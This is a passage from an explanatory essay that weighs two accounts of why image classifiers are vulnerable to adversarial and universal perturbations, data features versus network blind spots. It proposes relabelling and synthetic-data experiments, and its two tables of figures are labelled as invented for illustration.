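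A detector may similarly respond too strongly to a faint image of a bird's head. A relabelling experiment could then succeed even though a classifier could label the photographs accurately without being so sensitive.

Buckner also warns against dismissing every pattern that people can't see. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and can see real differences in a bird's plumage that are invisible to most people. A network might likewise detect real patterns that people miss.

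An artefact is a fault in the network only if the network could be just as accurate without it. Buckner takes one clear case from Goh, who described "containments" that mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. The two-pixel blind spot, with its score of $x_1 + 10x_2$, is a containment, and using $x_1$ alone would work just as well on real photographs.

To identify artefacts, Buckner recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and trusting the patterns that keep appearing, but it is hard to know what to vary. Early image-generating networks produced faint checkerboard patterns, which researchers traced to the step size in one of the networks' operations. Comparing ten networks with the same step size would have made the checkerboard look like a property of the data. For the same reason, the transfer of adversarial examples between similar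 classifiers is weak evidence that they reflect a property of the data.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what we would expect if one explanation accounted for all of the vulnerability.

| Measurement | Mismatch explanation | Blind-spot explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal that generalises | A new network trained on the perturbations classifies real photographs well, even after controls for leakage | The new network does no better than chance |
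| Transfer across architectures | Common, and often toward the intended class | Rare for accidental defects, but possible for defects that come from the optimiser or the data |
| Dependence on the label set | New labels on the same images produce different vulnerable directions | The vulnerable directions stay much the same |
| Change with more data | Vulnerability levels off, because the fragile patterns still predict labels | Vulnerability keeps falling as the data fill the gaps, unless the optimiser causes it |
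| Accuracy lost when the sensitive directions are removed | Accuracy falls, even if the network is retrained without them | Accuracy recovers fully after retraining |

The transfer and data rows are the least useful, because different versions of the blind-spot explanation predict different results. The last row is a fair test only if the network is retrained. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues made networks less accurate by filtering out the high-frequency information in images, which includes fine detail. That fits the mismatch explanation, but like the resampling test on AlexNet, it doesn't show how accurate a network retrained on filtered images would be.

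The three experiments below focus on the rows about labels and generalising signal, and on cases where researchers know in advance what evidence the images contain.

### The same images with different labels

Comparisons between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 change much more than the labels. A better experiment would change nothing else:

1. Collect photographs that each have two unrelated labels, such as the main object and the setting.
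2. Train several copies of one architecture on each set of labels, using the same images, loss, optimiser and number of training passes.
3. Compute untargeted universal perturbations for every network.
4. Test each pattern on networks that learned the same labels from a different random start, and on networks that learned the other labels.
5. Compare the fooling rates.

Fooling rates are a better measure here than inner products. Park and colleagues point out that inner products can be small even when two patterns carry much the same signal.

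The two label sets should have the same number of classes, because an attack can change a label more easily when there are many similar classes. The networks should also be equally accurate, preferably because the two tasks are ones the architecture learns equally well, since stopping some networks early would also change how much they had trained. All the patterns must meet the same norm bound, and the researchers should strengthen the attack until the fooling rates stop rising. Every object should appear equally often in every setting, so that a network cannot use evidence about the object to predict the setting.

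Some patterns fool networks just by obscuring the photograph, so the comparison also needs a baseline. Perlin noise of the same size would be a better baseline than unstructured noise because, like many universal perturbations, it has a visible texture.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the comparison would work. Suppose each of 200,000 photographs has one of ten object labels and one of ten setting labels. Five networks are trained on each set of labels, all ten networks reach 85% accuracy, and no adversarial pattern changes a pixel value by more than 10 levels. The table gives two possible outcomes, as average fooling rates in per cent.

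| Test (all figures invented) | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Network used to compute the pattern | 80 | 80 |
| Same labels, different random start | 60 | 60 |
| Different labels | 24 | 55 |
| Perlin noise, average over all networks | 15 | 15 |

In both outcomes, a pattern computed on another network with the same labels has a fooling rate 45 percentage points higher than that of Perlin noise. When the labels differ, the gap falls to 9 points in outcome A, about a fifth of the transferable effect, and to 40 points in outcome B, nearly nine-tenths of it.

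Outcome A would count against the idea that the architecture and optimiser produce the same blind spots whatever the network learns. It wouldn't rule out superposition, because networks that learn different features would also have different overlaps between those features. Outcome B would count against the mismatch explanation if the shared patterns don't predict both kinds of label. A texture, for example, might be slightly more common with certain objects and with certain settings, so researchers would have to run a relabelling test on the patterns for each task.

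Park and colleagues ran parts of this experiment by training one network on ten broad classes and another on the 60 original ImageNet classes within them. Several perturbations toward "feline" on the first network looked much alike, even when the researchers added a penalty to make them more varied. On the second network, perturbations toward individual bird classes showed the outline of a chicken, the neck of an ostrich and the colours of other species. The labels clearly affected the patterns, but patterns with different targets should look different anyway, and the comparison doesn't show whether the two networks were vulnerable along the same directions.

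*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) compared groups of 50 classes from CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. In groups where the classes were more alike, the DeepFool attack needed smaller perturbations to change the network's predictions, but the network was also less accurate. The photographs differed between the groups too, so the result can't separate the effect of fine labels from the effect of a harder task.

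*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) kept the photographs and merged the labels. Merging ImageNet's classes into 232 broader ones slightly lowered the robustness of networks that were later trained on another task. Merging 5,089 classes of plants and animals into 13 also lowered robustness somewhat. Robustness here meant coping with photographs from different sources, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the bird experiment, in which finer distinctions went with more vulnerability. We therefore can't predict from either study how the universal perturbations would change.

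### Synthetic images with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the patterns that predict labels in real photographs. If a network is fragile, a defender of the mismatch explanation can always suggest that it relies on some predictive pattern that researchers haven't found. Synthetic images can remove this possibility:

1. Build an image generator that gives the exact probability of any image under each class.
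2. Use those probabilities to compute the most accurate possible classifier.
3. Choose classes for which this classifier is also robust, so that the best use of the evidence doesn't require fragility.
4. Train ordinary networks on samples from the generator until they are almost as accurate as the best classifier.
5. Attack the networks and the best classifier within the same norm bound, using both image-specific and universal perturbations.
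6. Add a faint pattern that predicts the label, train new networks, and repeat the attacks.

*SynBench* (2022), a method for evaluating pretrained networks on artificial data, uses a simple case of this kind. Two equally common classes have normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best classifier checks the sign of $\mu^\top x$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\lVert\mu\rVert_2/\sigma)$ without an attack and

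$$\Phi\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2 - \varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

under $\ell_2$ perturbations of length $\varepsilon$. The same classifier is the best choice with or without the attack, as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$. With $\lVert\mu\rVert_2 = 3$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, its accuracy falls only from 99.87% to 99.38%. If a trained network matched the first figure but fell far below the second, the fault would be in the network. When the variance differs between directions, the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can differ, so fragility could again come from making the best use of the evidence.

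Whether a dataset has non-robust features can depend on the norm. The earlier weak-feature dataset, with 150,528 features, also has equal variance in every direction, and its $\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ is 3.88, so it is robust to short $\ell_2$ perturbations. Subtracting 0.02 from every feature is a tiny change under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, but it has an $\ell_2$ length of 7.76 and completely reverses the evidence. Researchers therefore have to choose the norm before concluding that the images contain no non-robust features.

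Researchers also have to check for leakage from the image generator. Slight differences in rounding or in the way the program draws edges could reveal the class. One way is to generate images without any of the intended differences between the classes and train a network on them. If nothing else reveals the class, the network should do no better than chance on new images.

The mismatch explanation would be hard to defend if networks were as accurate as the best classifier but remained fragile when the images contained no non-robust feature. The blind-spot explanation would be hard to defend if networks were robust at first, became fragile only after researchers added the faint pattern, and failed mainly when an attack changed that pattern. Researchers could also vary how predictive the faint pattern is. If the training objective is responsible, vulnerability should increase as the pattern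 becomes more predictive.

*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2021) came closest to this experiment. Richardson and Weiss built realistic image datasets for which they could calculate the best possible classifier, including one for distinguishing men from women. When the two classes differed in certain asymmetric ways, even the best classifier was vulnerable. On symmetric datasets the best classifier was robust, but convolutional networks trained on the same images were consistently vulnerable. Richardson and Weiss conclude that adversarial examples are often an avoidable bug.

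This is strong evidence for faults in the network, because the images didn't require an accurate classifier to be fragile. The cause of the faults is less clear. Richardson and Weiss also trained support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier, with a function that compares images by their distance from one another. The SVMs were consistently robust on the same data, and Richardson and Weiss found the same trend with real images, where the best classifier is unknown. But SVMs differ from convolutional networks in their loss as well as their structure, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

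In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares, the images also contained no fragile evidence, but the vulnerability depended on memorising wrong labels. A full version of the design should therefore include datasets with and without label errors, and vary the number of training images to test whether more data removes the vulnerability.

Filtering real photographs isn't an adequate substitute for building images from scratch. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* tested a standard network trained on CIFAR-10 images that researchers had rebuilt to contain mainly robust features. The network classified 42.2% of images correctly under attacks of 3 levels and 2.0% under attacks of 8 levels. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%. By the paper's measure, most successful attacks at 8 levels still used features of the data, so the standard network had apparently learned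 fragile ways to use even the rebuilt images.

### The relabelling test on large models

The relabelling results for universal perturbations come from small networks and datasets with ten classes. Park and colleagues didn't repeat the test on the full ImageNet dataset because building the training sets would have taken too much computation. No published study appears to have run it on universal perturbations from today's large vision models. Such a study could proceed as follows:

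1. Choose large models with similar ImageNet accuracy but different kinds of training, such as a transformer trained on labels, a CLIP encoder, and a self-supervised encoder with a final layer trained to name objects.
2. For each model and class, compute many targeted universal perturbations from different sets of photographs.
3. Add the patterns to new photographs, keep those that the model assigns to the target class, and give them that class as their label.
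4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on untouched photographs.
5. Repeat the procedure with image-specific perturbations, using the same number of images per class.

All the perturbations must meet the same norm bound. Researchers should report each attack's success rate, because keeping only the successful attacks can leave an unrepresentative set of photographs. They also need to balance the original classes within each target class, as Park and colleagues did, so that the visible object doesn't predict the new label. A separate run with fixed relabelling would control for leakage.

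The hardest problem is that the new network might memorise the patterns. To test for this, the researchers should hold back some patterns for each class and check whether the new network recognises them on new photographs. If it doesn't, it has only memorised the patterns it saw, and a low score on untouched photographs is weak evidence about what universal perturbations contain in general.

The test also needs a positive control that uses evidence known to predict the label. For example, the researchers could take as many real photographs of birds as there are universal patterns for that class, make them as faint as the universal perturbations, and add each one to many other images labelled "bird". If a new network can't learn to recognise real birds from this training set, a failure to learn from universal perturbations wouldn't show that the perturbations lack useful information.

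If the network learned from the faint photographs but stayed at chance with the universal perturbations, that would count against the mismatch explanation for those perturbations. High accuracy after fixed relabelling would count against the blind-spot explanation, especially if networks with different architectures and training methods could all learn from the same patterns. This accuracy wouldn't show that the large model needs the patterns to classify ordinary photographs accurately, because they could still be artefacts of the kind Buckner describes. A test of whether it needs them would be to retrain it to ignore the patterns and measure whether it became less accurate on those photographs.
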